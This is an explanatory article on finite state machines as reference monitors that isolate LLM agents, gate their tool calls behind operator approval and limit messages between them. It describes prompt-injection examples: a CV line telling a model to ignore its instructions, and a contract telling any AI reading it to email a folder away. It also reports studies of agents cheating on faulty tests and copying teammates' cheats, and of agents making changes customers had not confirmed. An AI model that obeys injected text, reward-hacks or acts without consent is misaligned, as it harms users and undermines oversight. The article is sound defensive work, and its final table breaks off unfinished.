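# Finite state machines for isolating AI models and restricting the messages between them

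## What does it mean to put a finite state machine in charge of AI models?

Some AI systems divide a task among several language models, run each model in its own isolated session, and use ordinary program code to control which model may act next, what it may do and where its messages may go. Developers can write this code as a finite state machine, which has a fixed list of states and rules for which events the system accepts in each state and which state comes next. The models propose actions, and the machine accepts or rejects each one by looking up a rule, without using a model to decide.

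The purpose is security. Text from outside can mislead a language model, and models sometimes take actions that nobody asked for. Rules in ordinary code apply the same way whether or not the model making a request has gone wrong. No single paper introduced the whole design, and its parts come from computer security, the theory of communication protocols, and research on AI agents from 2025 and 2026. These sources use different terms.

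### States, events and transitions

A deterministic finite state machine has five parts, written (S, Σ, s₀, δ, F). S is a finite set of states and Σ a finite set of events. The machine begins in the start state s₀. The transition function δ takes a state and an event and returns the next state, so δ(s, e) = s′ means event e moves the machine from s to s′. Each permitted move is called a transition. F is the set of final states, in which a run may properly end.

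For example, an office door that locks itself behind each person has two states, Locked and Unlocked. The two events are someone showing a valid badge and someone pushing the door. Locked is the start state and also the only final state, since the door should not be left unlocked at the end of the day.

| State | Event | Next state | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | badge | Unlocked | The bolt opens |
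| Locked | push | none | The door stays shut |
| Unlocked | badge | Unlocked | Nothing changes |
| Unlocked | push | Locked | One person passes and the bolt closes |

The second row has no next state because δ is undefined there. The formal definition allows such gaps, and it makes sense for a security mechanism to treat them as refusals, so the machine stays in its current state and the event has no effect. The system can then do only what the designer has listed.

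A push has different results in the two states. The current state holds the part of the past that matters for the next decision. If the badge stands for the operator's approval and the push for running a command, the same table lets through one command per approval. But the door doesn't record whose badge opened it, and a machine like this would accept a destructive command after the operator had approved a harmless one. Practical machines therefore add registers and guards. A register is a stored value, such as the text of the approved command. A guard is a condition that must hold before the machine takes a transition, such as the submitted command matching the stored text. The named states stay few, but a register can hold text of any length, which makes it harder to prove what the machine can do.

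Research on agents uses several variants of this definition. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines a monitor as a start state plus two functions. The first takes the current state, a tool and the tool's arguments, and returns a response and a new state. The second updates the state after each step of the agent, and can for example withdraw a tool once the agent has read untrusted text. In one of the paper's examples, the state is the set of tools that the agent may still use. With n tools there are at most 2ⁿ such sets, so this is a finite state machine. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more loosely. It describes a protected agent as a finite state machine, but the state is the agent's execution history, which grows with every step. The finite part of the system is the set of records used by the rules, such as whether an approval is still outstanding.

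### Tools, terminals and injected instructions

A language model takes in text and produces text. It has no other direct effect on the world until someone connects it to tools. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) describes the usual way to do this. The developer tells the model to write a request in a special form whenever a task calls for a tool, such as a mailbox search. Ordinary code scans the model's output for that form, runs the search and puts the result into the model's next prompt. A model that works in such a loop is an agent. Every tool call passes through ordinary code before it runs, so a developer can put a state machine at that point.

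A model terminal is the isolated session through which one model receives input and issues output or commands. The term is not standard. The closest term in current use is "terminal agent", which *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) uses for agents that act by giving shell commands to an operating system. The terminal is inside a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, programs and networks a process can reach.

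Prompt injection is text in outside data that a model treats as an instruction. David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate, and the model may comply. SQL injection is a similar attack on databases, but programmers can stop it by passing the user's input separately from the command, so that the database never runs the input as a command. Language models have no such guaranteed separation. Developers can label outside text as data, which makes attacks harder, but the model still predicts its next word from all the text it receives, including the label. David C thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never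 be fully fixed. Six months later, Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reported that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit group for software security, still called it an "unresolved problem".

An injected instruction can do limited damage through a model that can only write summaries. It becomes dangerous when the model can send mail, spend money or run commands, because whoever wrote the outside text can then use those permissions. Security engineers call such a model a confused deputy, a program with privileges that someone without them tricks into acting on their behalf. David C advises developers to plan for the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. He also passes on a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges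 should drop to that party's level.

Under this rule, a single agent that opens an email from a stranger should from then on have only the stranger's permissions, which usually means none, so it cannot finish its job. Brauchler's *Analyzing Secure AI Architectures*, written for the security firm NCC Group, concludes that developers should separate the model that reads untrusted data from the model that holds permissions, instead of trying to stop injection inside the model.

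### Roles and layers

An example system has three models and a human operator. The Reader sees outside documents but has no tools. The Planner chooses the steps of the task and never sees outside text. The Worker runs commands in a sandbox, and the operator approves those commands. The three models can be copies of the same one. Brauchler points out that a similar arrangement requires different sets of permissions but not different underlying models.

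An injected instruction in a document now reaches the Reader, which can at worst return a wrong answer. That answer may still steer the Planner, so the Reader's messages need limits too. The separation also lasts only while something enforces it.

The bottom layer of enforcement is the isolated environment, which consists of the hardware, the operating system and the sandboxes that keep each model's session apart from the other sessions and from the network. The reference monitor runs on top of it. This is the trusted code that checks every action and message before it takes effect, and the finite state machine inside it supplies its rules. The models form the next layer and can reach each other and the outside world only through the monitor. People form the top layer. An administrator writes the rules beforehand, and the operator approves individual commands while the system runs.

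The models are the only untrusted layer. The monitor's limits must hold even if all three models do whatever an attacker wants. Everything else belongs, at least in part, to the trusted computing base, the parts that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. For example, Sistla and colleagues trust the core of the operating system, the layer that traces a program's requests to that core, the file system overlay, the network proxy, the code that infers what a command did, and the compiler and proof checker behind their rules.

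*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, counts human reviewers among the trusted parts. Its monitor checks that an approval exists and then uses it up, but it cannot check whether the reviewer judged correctly.

The trusted part of a system can also depend on a model indirectly. Zhang and colleagues' rules run without a model, but a language model fills in some of the records the rules consult, including whether an argument came from an untrusted source. A document that fools the model could make a record false, and the rules would then consistently give the wrong answer.

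### Four requirements on the monitor

A reference monitor has to meet four requirements:

- It cannot be bypassed: no action has a route around it.
- It can be evaluated: people can analyse and test it completely.
- It is always invoked: it runs on every action, without exemptions.
- It cannot be tampered with: nothing under its control can alter it.

The first and third overlap, and together they amount to complete mediation, the requirement that no action or message can avoid the reference monitor. They fail in different ways, however. A network connection that the administrator forgot to close is a bypass, because its traffic never reaches the monitor. If the monitor is on the right path but one class of requests gets through unchecked, the system does not always invoke the monitor.

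The idea dates from a study for the US Air Force. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) lists three requirements: the mechanism must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyze and test completely. It also requires a proof of security to show, among other things, that nobody can circumvent the mechanism.

Anderson also shows how a real system could fail all of these requirements. On a Honeywell computer of the time, the hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not solve the problem, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to analyse completely, and several teams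 had already broken into it.

A finite state machine helps mainly with evaluation, because a person can read through a table of a dozen states and a few dozen transitions, and a program can check every path through it. The table doesn't help with the other three requirements. Those depend on the sandbox and the code around the machine, so even a perfect table protects very little if the sandbox leaks.

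### Where the design comes from

Anderson's panel worried about a malicious user with a legitimate account who runs his own programs on a shared machine. A language model with a terminal is in much the same position, because it already has access to the system and works by issuing requests.

The first proposals to contain AI in this way were meant for more powerful systems. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) asked how researchers could safely test an artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human ability across most intellectual tasks, without knowing its motives. They proposed a container with overlapping layers, built partly from existing sandboxes and virtual machines, that would block unintended channels, protect the logs and allow a clean reset after each test. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar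 and Yampolskiy (2017) also argued for security boundaries inside the container, so that the AI could not disable the tripwires that would shut it down or learn how they worked. They regarded containment as a tool for testing, not a long-term solution.

Those papers deal with danger from the AI itself, whereas in prompt injection a third party attacks through the AI. The older work still applies because a monitor that doesn't rely on the model behaving well can cover both cases.

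Willison proposed this split between models in April 2023. A privileged model holds the tools and takes input only from trusted sources, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller between them, which is regular software, stores whatever the quarantined model produces and gives the privileged model only a variable name for it. The Planner and the Reader are divided the same way. Willison called his solution "pretty bad", partly because it is complicated to build and because a single mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection.

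Brauchler describes a version that uses an explicit state machine, and reports that it has succeeded in mature applications. The application moves between modes, and each mode gives the model only the functions it needs. For example, a model that summarises product reviews has no purchase function. In the strictest variant, only the user's own input can move the application into the mode that has one. Brauchler warns that these state machines become unwieldy and hard to debug in complex products.

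The monitors of 2026 are stateful, meaning that their response to a request depends on what happened earlier. In an example from Sistla and colleagues, an agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside website, copies a confidential inventory into the report file, and then issues the same upload command again. The monitor must allow the first upload but refuse the second, which would now leak the inventory. Their system runs each command in a throwaway sandbox, observes its effects, and keeps them only if the rules permit.

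These systems store different things as state. In Sistla and colleagues' system, the state includes sensitivity labels on files and on what the agent has read. In Shivakumar and colleagues' system, it includes a ledger of permissions, and an attempt to send a message uses up the permission even if the attempt fails. *Trident* (2026) comes closest to a literal finite state machine. Its policies are finite automata with registers, inside a reference monitor whose guarantees don't depend on any of the system's three models.

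## How does the machine decide what a model may do next?

A finite state machine can act at two points in an agent's loop of prompts and tool calls. Before a prompt goes out, the machine determines which tools the prompt lists. After the model replies with a tool call, the machine determines whether that call runs.

### One control step

With the machine in place, each turn has six parts:

1. The monitor reads the current state s and the registers.
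2. It computes the allowed actions, which are the actions a for which the transition function δ(s, a) has a value.
3. It calls the model whose turn it is and offers only those actions.
4. It checks the model's proposal. The action must be in the allowed set, its arguments must have the right form, and any guard must hold.
5. It executes the action, or refuses it and returns an error to the model.
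6. It updates the state. After a refusal the state stays as it was.

Current models can make several calls in one reply, so the order of checks and state updates matters. If the monitor checked every call against the state at the start of the turn, two commands could pass on a single approval. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes a setting that limits a reply to at most one call. A monitor can also check the calls one at a time and update the state after each.

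The state often has to change after the action, because the next state depends on the result. For example, an identity check leads to one state if it succeeds and another if it fails. The monitor must then hold back other events until the action finishes, or it would evaluate them against an outdated state.

### The example machine

The system of Reader, Planner, Worker and operator can run on a machine with six states and nine events. It starts in Idle. Each cell below gives the next state, and a dash means the monitor refuses the event.

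| State | task | query | answer | propose | yes | no | result | finish | stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Plan | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | Halt |
| Plan | – | Read | – | Approve | – | – | – | Idle | Halt |
| Read | – | – | Plan | – | – | – | – | – | Halt |
| Approve | – | – | – | – | Run | Plan | – | – | Halt |
| Run | – | – | – | – | – | – | Plan | – | Halt |
| Halt | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

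The designer writes down transitions for 13 of the 54 pairs of state and event, and the monitor refuses the other 41 by default. Each event also has a fixed sender. The operator sends *task*, *yes* and *no*. The Planner sends *query*, *propose* and *finish*, the Reader sends *answer*, and the Worker sends *result*. Either the operator or the monitor can send *stop*. The monitor identifies the sender by the terminal a message comes from, so if the Planner writes "yes", that is only text in the Planner's session.

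Suppose the operator wants the renewal date from a supplier's contract added to a calendar file. The task moves the machine to Plan, and the Planner asks for the date. In Read, the Reader opens the contract and answers. Back in Plan, the Planner proposes a command that adds the date to the file. The monitor stores the command's exact text in a register, moves the machine to Approve and shows the operator the text. If the operator answers *yes*, the Worker submits the command in Run, and a guard compares it with the register before the sandbox executes it. The output returns as *result*, the monitor clears the register, and the Planner finishes the task.

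Suppose the contract contains a hidden line telling any AI that reads it to email the whole folder to a stranger. Even if the Reader obeys, the only event it can send is *answer*. A command from the Reader has no entry in the Read row, so the monitor refuses it. The table does not prevent the Reader from returning a false date.

The table also handles some accidents. If the operator clicks the approval button twice, the second *yes* normally arrives in the Run state and has no effect. But if it is delayed until after the Planner has proposed another command, it could approve that one by mistake. The approval therefore needs its own guard, requiring the *yes* to identify the command the operator saw.

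No model runs in Idle, Approve or Halt. No event leads out of Halt, and only an administrator can reset the machine, through a procedure outside the table. Because there are so few states, a program can check claims like these for every possible sequence of events.

### Withholding a tool or rejecting a call

The monitor can apply the table before the model replies, by withholding tools that are illegal in the current state, or afterwards, by rejecting illegal calls before they run. Security depends on rejection, since a model can write a call to a tool that is missing from its list, perhaps because the name appeared in an earlier turn. Withholding makes such attempts rarer, so the model wastes fewer turns on calls that will fail.

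The simplest way to withhold a tool is to delete it from the list, but this has two drawbacks. The first is cost. Providers cache the processed beginning of a prompt and charge less to reuse it if it hasn't changed. Tool definitions come near the beginning, so changing them invalidates the entire cache, according to Anthropic's *Tool use with prompt caching*. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025), an account of building the agent Manus, reported that uncached input cost ten times as much as cached input for Claude Sonnet.

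The second drawback is that earlier turns still refer to the deleted tools. Ji found that this confused models and led them to make malformed or invented calls. In *Concordat*, Sikaroudi (2026) reports a similar problem from the first live run of a Python library that enforces state machines on agents. The model treated an earlier result as unreliable because the tool that had produced it was no longer on the list. Sikaroudi then added a sentence to the prompt explaining that tools appear step by step, and listed the currently allowed actions at the end of every tool result.

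Manus instead keeps the list of tools fixed and prevents the model from choosing forbidden ones. A language model writes its output in small pieces called tokens, choosing each from a set of scores. A state machine in Manus adjusts those scores so that the model cannot begin the name of a forbidden tool. The names of all browser tools start with one prefix and those of all command-line tools with another, so the machine can block or permit a whole group at once. For models that run on a provider's servers, OpenAI offers a setting that restricts calls to a subset of the listed tools, which leaves the list and its cache intact. Anthropic has a beta feature for adding and removing tools during a conversation without editing earlier turns. In these cases the provider's software withholds the tools, and the monitor should still check every call itself, or that software becomes part of the trusted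 computing base.

Withholding tools can also make an agent complete fewer tasks. In *ToolChoiceConfusion*, Babu and Iyer (2026) gave four models 102 invented office tasks and a registry of 100 tools. When the models saw every tool, they completed 83% of the tasks. When they saw only the tools whose required inputs were available, about six per step, they completed 65%, although premature actions, such as sending or deleting too early, fell from 0.03 per task to zero. When they saw only the next tool on the shortest path to the goal, they completed 99%.

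The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because a model offered only one tool has almost nothing left to choose. The method also requires knowing the goal and every tool's effects in advance. The tools were simulated, and the models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, are now old. The middle result is the relevant one for a security machine, which lists what is permitted rather than what is useful. Its designer can't assume a shorter list will help the model.

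### Concordat

Concordat, which Sikaroudi published in October 2026, both withholds and rejects. Its protocols have the same five parts as a deterministic finite state machine, with actions in place of events. The difference is that δ returns a set of possible next states, and the outcome of the action determines which one the session enters. The library accepts a protocol only if it meets five conditions:

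- There is at least one final state.
- Final states allow no actions.
- Every action allowed in a state leads to at least one next state.
- Every state can be reached from the start state.
- Every state can reach a final state.

The fifth condition rules out dead ends. The example machine passes all five if Halt is its only final state, but it passes the fifth too easily because *stop* leads to Halt from every other state. If the designer forgot the transition from Read back to Plan, every task that consulted the Reader would get stuck in Read until someone stopped it, and the check would still pass. A better check for this machine would ignore *stop* and test whether every working state has a path back to Idle.

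Developers write an ordinary Python class instead of writing out the protocol. Each method is a tool, marked with the state in which it is legal and the state it leads to. In Sikaroudi's example, a refund agent first verifies the customer's identity, which leads to "verified" or "denied". It can then propose a refund, which leads to "awaiting approval". If the program calls a method in the wrong state, the library raises an error before any of the method's code runs, so the call has no side effects.

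Only a human can approve the refund. The model can request approval, but the decision comes from an approver function that the application supplies. Approval and rejection are separate transitions, like *yes* and *no* in the example machine.

Each agent can also have a budget of tokens, tool calls and dollars. Without a budget, a model could repeat a forbidden request indefinitely, because a refusal leaves the state unchanged. An agent that hands work to another agent must give up part of its own budget, so the two cannot both use the same allowance (an early version had a bug here). The library deducts tokens and tool calls automatically, but the application has to deduct dollars because the library does not include model prices.

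Concordat also checks subclasses, which are new agents that a developer builds by extending an existing one. The library walks through every path of the new agent and tracks which states the original agent could be in at the same point. An action that both agents share moves both forward, and the library rejects the subclass if the original would not allow that action there. An action that exists only in the new agent leaves the original where it was. Suppose a developer extends the refund agent with a tool called instant_refund, which goes straight from the start to "refunded". The original is still at the start when the new agent enters "refunded", so the library rejects the subclass. A subclass also cannot turn a human-only step into an ordinary one.

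The check compares the names and order of states and actions but does not examine what a tool does. A new tool that paid out money and left the agent in the start state would pass.

### The airline test

Sikaroudi tested the library on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays a customer and an agent uses the airline's booking tools. The airline's policy requires the agent to describe any change and obtain an explicit "yes" before making it. The standard agent had this rule only in its prompt. The Concordat agent had a protocol with two states, *chatting* and *confirmed*. The agent could look up information in either state, but it could change bookings only in *confirmed*. The session entered *confirmed* when the customer's latest message included the word "yes", "yeah" or "yep", and it returned to *chatting* after any other message.

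With the benchmark's cooperative customers, Claude Haiku 5.5 followed the rule on all 50 tasks without enforcement. Sikaroudi therefore added pressure by having the customer refuse the agent's first request for confirmation and say something like "just do it and stop asking". The customer said yes only if the agent asked again, so a careful agent could still complete every task.

| Model | Agent | Task-runs passed | Task-runs with an unconfirmed change |
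|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | standard | 112 of 128 | 29 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 105 of 128 | 0 |
| gpt-4.1 | standard | 20 of 50 | 13 |
| gpt-4.1 | Concordat | 22 of 50 | 0 |

In one task, a customer wanted to downgrade a family's flights and answered the request for confirmation with "just do it". The standard agent, running on gpt-4.1, created a booking nobody had asked for and failed the task. The Concordat agent explained that it needed a clear yes, received one and made the correct change.

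The Concordat agent could only score zero in the table, because the protocol and the measurement use the same test for a "yes". The useful result is how often the standard agent broke the rule. Sikaroudi read the customer messages before 49 of the flagged changes. In 47 cases, the customer had either pushed back or confirmed nothing. In the other two, the customer had said "go ahead", and counting those as consent would lower the gpt-4.1 figure from 13 tasks to 12.

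The benchmark's scoring missed most of the violations. In the first Haiku run, the standard agent made unconfirmed changes in 13 tasks but received full marks for 8 of them, because the database ended up as the customer wanted. A developer who looked only at the scores would have had no reason to add enforcement.

Enforcement may have reduced task success at first. With Haiku, the Concordat agent passed seven fewer task-runs than the standard agent, though the difference was not statistically significant. In 11 of the 13 task-runs that only the standard agent passed, the Concordat agent had given up and transferred the customer to a human. Sikaroudi then added instructions to keep asking, and with gpt-4.1 the Concordat agent passed two more tasks than the standard agent. Because the model and the instructions changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

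The pressure test covered one domain and two models. One model, gpt-4.1, dates from April 2025, and neither is among the strongest current models, which might resist pressure better. The customers were simulated, and Sikaroudi devised the pressure. The keyword test is crude enough to accept "yes, but not that one", and the two-state protocol doesn't tie a yes to a particular change. Sikaroudi recommends a structured confirmation, such as a button, for real use. The register in the example machine goes further by tying the approval to the exact text of one command.

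### Who decides that a condition is met?

In many systems that their developers call finite state machines, a model decides when to change state. Zhang, Liu and Xiao (2025), in *MetaAgent*, have a language model design the whole machine, including its agents, states and the conditions for moving between them, which are in ordinary English. In a machine for software development, the step from writing code to testing it requires that the "code is clean, efficient, and functional". A second model, the condition verifier, reads the agent's output and judges whether it meets a condition. If so, the system moves to the corresponding state, which may be an earlier one. If not, the agent gets feedback and tries again.

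On a small set of software tasks, MetaAgent's systems passed 85% of the checkpoints, compared with 35% for the hand-designed MetaGPT. When MetaAgent's systems could not return to earlier states, their score also fell to 35%, because a tester that found a bug could not send the work back to the programmer. Zhang and colleagues reject transitions that depend on fixed strings in the output, because such rules adapt badly to complex situations. For example, a rule in code cannot determine whether a design is robust.

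The same flexibility makes the machine unsuitable as a security boundary. The verifier reads the agent's output and its tools' responses, which can include text from web pages. A page could state that every test has passed, and the verifier might accept this as true. The verifier is as vulnerable to prompt injection as any other model, and this kind of machine puts it in the trusted computing base.

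The two kinds of machine differ in which transitions an attacker could cause by writing the output of every model. In the example machine, the attacker could send *query*, *answer*, *propose*, *result* and *finish*, each only in the state that accepts it, but could not send *yes*, so no command would run without the operator's approval. The models in this machine still make many choices, such as when to consult the Reader, but they cannot approve a command. In MetaAgent, the attacker could cause every transition.

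*MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes an intermediate arrangement in an agent that builds engineering simulations. The model names the next state, and code checks that the table permits the move. The agent therefore can't go from generating a simulation model to committing it without passing through verification. But the agent itself carries out the verification and declares the result, so the code enforces the order of the steps but not their quality. The agent can also run shell commands in every state, and only its tool for searching documentation is limited to one state. The machine is meant to keep the model's prompt short over long tasks, and it does that without restricting the model much.

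Code can also decide a transition using a value that came from a model. *XFlow* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents a workflow language in which agents write their results into typed variables. Each value starts as a proposal, and other steps can rely on it only after the system has checked its form and a human has approved it, if approval is required. Conditions on these variables control the transitions, and XFlow can block sensitive tools until the user has confirmed. Even though code evaluates the conditions, an attacker who controls the models can set a variable that records another model's verdict that a draft is good enough, but not one that records a human's approval.

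Li and colleagues tested XFlow on a later version of the customer-service benchmark, with two models in three domains. The share of conversations that followed the rules rose in all six combinations. The largest rise was from 64% to 100%, for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on telecom tasks. Three of the six stayed below 100%, and the lowest reached 82.5%. XFlow can either block a tool or nudge the agent towards the missing step and leave the decision to the model.

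A designer can still use a model's judgement safely if that judgement can only add restrictions. In the example machine, a fourth model could review each proposed command before the operator sees it and send any it rejects back to the Planner. If an attacker tricked this model into passing a harmful command, the operator would still have to approve it. The attacker could also make the model reject every command, which would stop the work without letting any command run.

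## How does the machine control which models may talk to each other, and when?

A message from one model to another is an event, so a state machine can accept or refuse it just as it would a tool call. Developers restrict which models can message each other partly to defend against attackers. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) found in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* that when models chose who acted next, text in a malicious file or web page could redirect work to an unsafe agent. Bad behaviour can also spread between models without an attacker.

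### How cheating spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Making the faulty test pass counted as cheating. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

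Vaid then placed agents in teams that shared a file. The file listed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and labelled it "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat gave only partial protection. In another experiment, a reviewing model approved one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the file, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it cheated.

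The largest experiment used networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The effect depended on the task, since none of the 3,055 agents that worked on a second problem cheated. It also depended on the model. Most experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

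In most of these experiments the cheat spread through a file, not through messages. A monitor that checks every message but lets two models open the same folder would miss it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar case, in which the platform saved every accepted proof to a shared library and agents looking there for good techniques found fraudulent proofs. Unwanted behaviour can also spread through routes that no designer planned, such as the message board in an incident covered by the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. A list of permitted routes therefore has to include shared files, memories and logs, and the sandbox has to block every route not on the list.

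Closing a route between agents, such as a team chat, also blocks the warnings they could send through it. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents saw the work of six teammates, one of whom had cheated. Without a warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, 12 cheated, and after two warnings, 2 did.

Giving a fresh agent only the previous agent's notes may be a reasonable compromise. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively.

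### A relay, a graph and a protocol

The simplest way to control routes is to have a central monitor relay every message, as in the example system. The monitor can then log all traffic in one place, but it still needs rules about which messages to forward.

The rules can be a fixed graph of permitted links. The designer lists pairs of sender and receiver, and the monitor drops any message whose pair is not on the list. In the example system, the Reader, Planner and Worker form six possible pairs, and the list includes all but the two between the Reader and the Worker.

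Designers have to check the graph for indirect paths as well as direct links. The Reader can write to the Planner and the Planner can write to the Worker, so content from a document can still reach the Worker in two steps. Removing the direct link from the Reader to the Worker only ensures that this content passes through the Planner, which helps if the monitor also limits what the Reader's messages can contain.

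A graph also ignores time. If it permits the Planner to send commands to the Worker, it permits this before the operator has approved anything. A protocol adds the order of messages, by making the set of open links depend on the current state. The example machine does this as follows:

| State | Planner to Reader | Reader to Planner | Planner to Worker | Worker to Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | – | – | – | – |
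| Plan | *query* | – | – | – |
| Read | – | *answer* | – | – |
| Approve | – | – | the stored command, after *yes* | – |
| Run | – | – | – | *result* |
| Halt | – | – | – | – |

Each of the four links opens in only one state. The link from the Planner to the Worker is indirect because the register holds the command until the operator answers *yes*.

The order rules out several messages that the graph would permit. The Reader cannot send an unrequested answer or two answers in a row, and the Worker cannot report a result before it has a command. However, the table doesn't limit repetition, so the Planner could question the Reader a thousand times in one task. To prevent that, the machine needs a register that counts the queries and a guard that checks the count.

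### When each participant has its own machine

The example uses one machine for the whole conversation, and the models take turns. Brand and Zafiropulo (1983), in *On Communicating Finite-State Machines*, point out that when a single finite state machine describes an entire system, including the messages in transit, exhaustive analysis can answer every question about it. The disadvantage is that the models must wait for each other, so the Reader can't open the next document while the Worker runs a command. To let the models work at the same time, a developer can give each participant its own machine and queue the messages between them.

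Brand and Zafiropulo studied communicating finite state machines, in which each participant is a finite state machine and each pair of participants has a queue in each direction. A transition either adds a message to the end of an outgoing queue or removes one from the front of an incoming queue. A message can take any amount of time to arrive. The global state consists of the current state of every machine and the contents of every queue.

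Even small protocols of this kind can go wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a user sends a request to a server and waits for the reply "done". If the server detects a fault in itself while idle, it sends an alarm and waits for the user to acknowledge it. If the user sends a request just as the server sends an alarm, the request arrives while the server is waiting for an acknowledgement, and the alarm arrives while the user is waiting for "done". The first version of the protocol doesn't specify what should happen next. If the designer lets both sides accept the unexpected message and keep waiting, they wait forever.

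This is a deadlock, in which every queue is empty and no participant can send anything. Refusing unexpected messages, as the example machine does, would not help because both messages would disappear and both sides would still be waiting. Refusal by default prevents forbidden actions but can't guarantee that the work continues.

A person or a program may be able to find such problems in a particular protocol, but Brand and Zafiropulo showed that no program can do so for every protocol if the queues have no size limit. Although each machine is finite, the machines can use unlimited queues as unlimited memory by storing symbols there and reading them back later. They can therefore imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A general test for deadlock would then also determine whether any given program eventually stops, which is known to be impossible.

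The same result applies to a more important question for security, which is whether a given message can ever arrive while its receiver is in a given state. One example is the delayed approval that arrives after the Planner has proposed a different command. No general method can rule out such cases in a system with unlimited queues.

Limiting the queues solves the problem in principle, because the number of global states is then finite. With N participants of at most k states each, m kinds of message per queue and at most h messages in a queue, the number of global states is at most

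k^N × (1 + m + m² + … + m^h)^(N(N−1)).

Three participants with six states each and three kinds of message per queue have at most 884,736 global states if each queue can hold one message, and about 1.04 billion if each can hold two. A computer can easily check the smaller number. Most of these states may be unreachable, but the growth is still an obstacle. According to *Exposure to Deadlock for Communicating Processes is Hard to Detect*, a 1983 Cornell University report, checking for deadlock with bounded first-in-first-out queues is PSPACE-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case.

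The program must also include the queue limit in its checks, because the limit can cause a new deadlock. If a sender must wait whenever a queue is full, two participants can each end up waiting for space in the other's queue.

### Writing the whole protocol first

Designers can avoid much of this analysis by writing one protocol for the whole system and deriving each participant's part from it, instead of writing separate machines and then working out what they do together. This derivation is called projection.

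The best-known version of the method is multiparty session types. *A Synthetic Reconstruction of Multiparty Session Types* (2025) explains it with a protocol in which Alice sends a number to Bob, and Bob then sends a true-or-false value to Carol. The description of this whole exchange is the global type. Projecting the global type onto Bob gives his local type, which is to receive a number from Alice and then send a true-or-false value to Carol. Finally, a program called a type checker compares each participant's code with its local type before anything runs.

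Projection sometimes fails. *An Automata-theoretic Basis for Specification and Type Checking of Multiparty Protocols* (Stutz and D'Osualdo, 2025) describes an election in which an arbiter tells one of two candidates that it has won. The protocol works if the winner must then inform the loser, but not if the loser must inform the winner. The loser has received no message, so it can't distinguish losing from an election that the arbiter has not yet decided.

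Stutz and D'Osualdo give a condition that makes such problems detectable. Wherever the protocol branches, a single participant must send the first message of every branch, and those messages must differ. For a large class of protocols that meet this condition, their algorithm finds correct local machines whenever any exist. Without the condition, no algorithm can do this for every protocol.

The example machine mostly meets this condition, because the Planner makes every choice in Plan and the operator chooses between *yes* and *no* in Approve. The exception is *stop*, which the operator or the monitor can send at any time. This causes no difficulty with one central monitor, which puts all events in order. A designer who split the machine into separate local machines would need to handle *stop* outside the protocol, for example by shutting down the sandboxes.

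The last step of the method doesn't work for language models, because a type checker can't verify in advance what a model will write. Sikaroudi gives this reason for enforcing Concordat's protocols while the agent runs. Concordat covers one agent at a time, and Sikaroudi leaves projection from a protocol with several participants to future work. The necessary kind of monitor exists in other fields. *From High-Level Types to Low-Level Monitors* (2026) presents a tool that generates a monitor for drone communications from a global protocol. The monitor sits at the network boundary between the participants and checks the messages that cross it.

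### ZipperGen

Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, apply projection to language models. Their system, ZipperGen, is based on a standard notation for communication protocols. A message sequence chart has a vertical line for each participant and an arrow for each message, with time running downwards. One chart shows one possible run. A ZipperGen workflow describes a whole set of charts, using four kinds of step:

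- One participant sends a message to another.
- One participant performs an action, such as calling a model, using a tool or asking a human.
- One named participant decides which of two branches the workflow follows.
- One named participant decides whether a loop continues.

The workflow names in advance the participant that makes each choice, called the decider. ZipperGen goes through the workflow step by step and produces a local program for each participant. A message becomes a "send" in the sender's program and a "receive" in the receiver's, and appears in no other program. An action appears only in the program of the participant that performs it. For a branch or loop, the decider's program makes the choice and then sends a control message to every other participant that could have a part in what follows, and their programs wait for that message.

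Part of the example system would project like this:

| Step in the global workflow | Planner's program | Reader's program | Worker's program |
|---|---|---|---|
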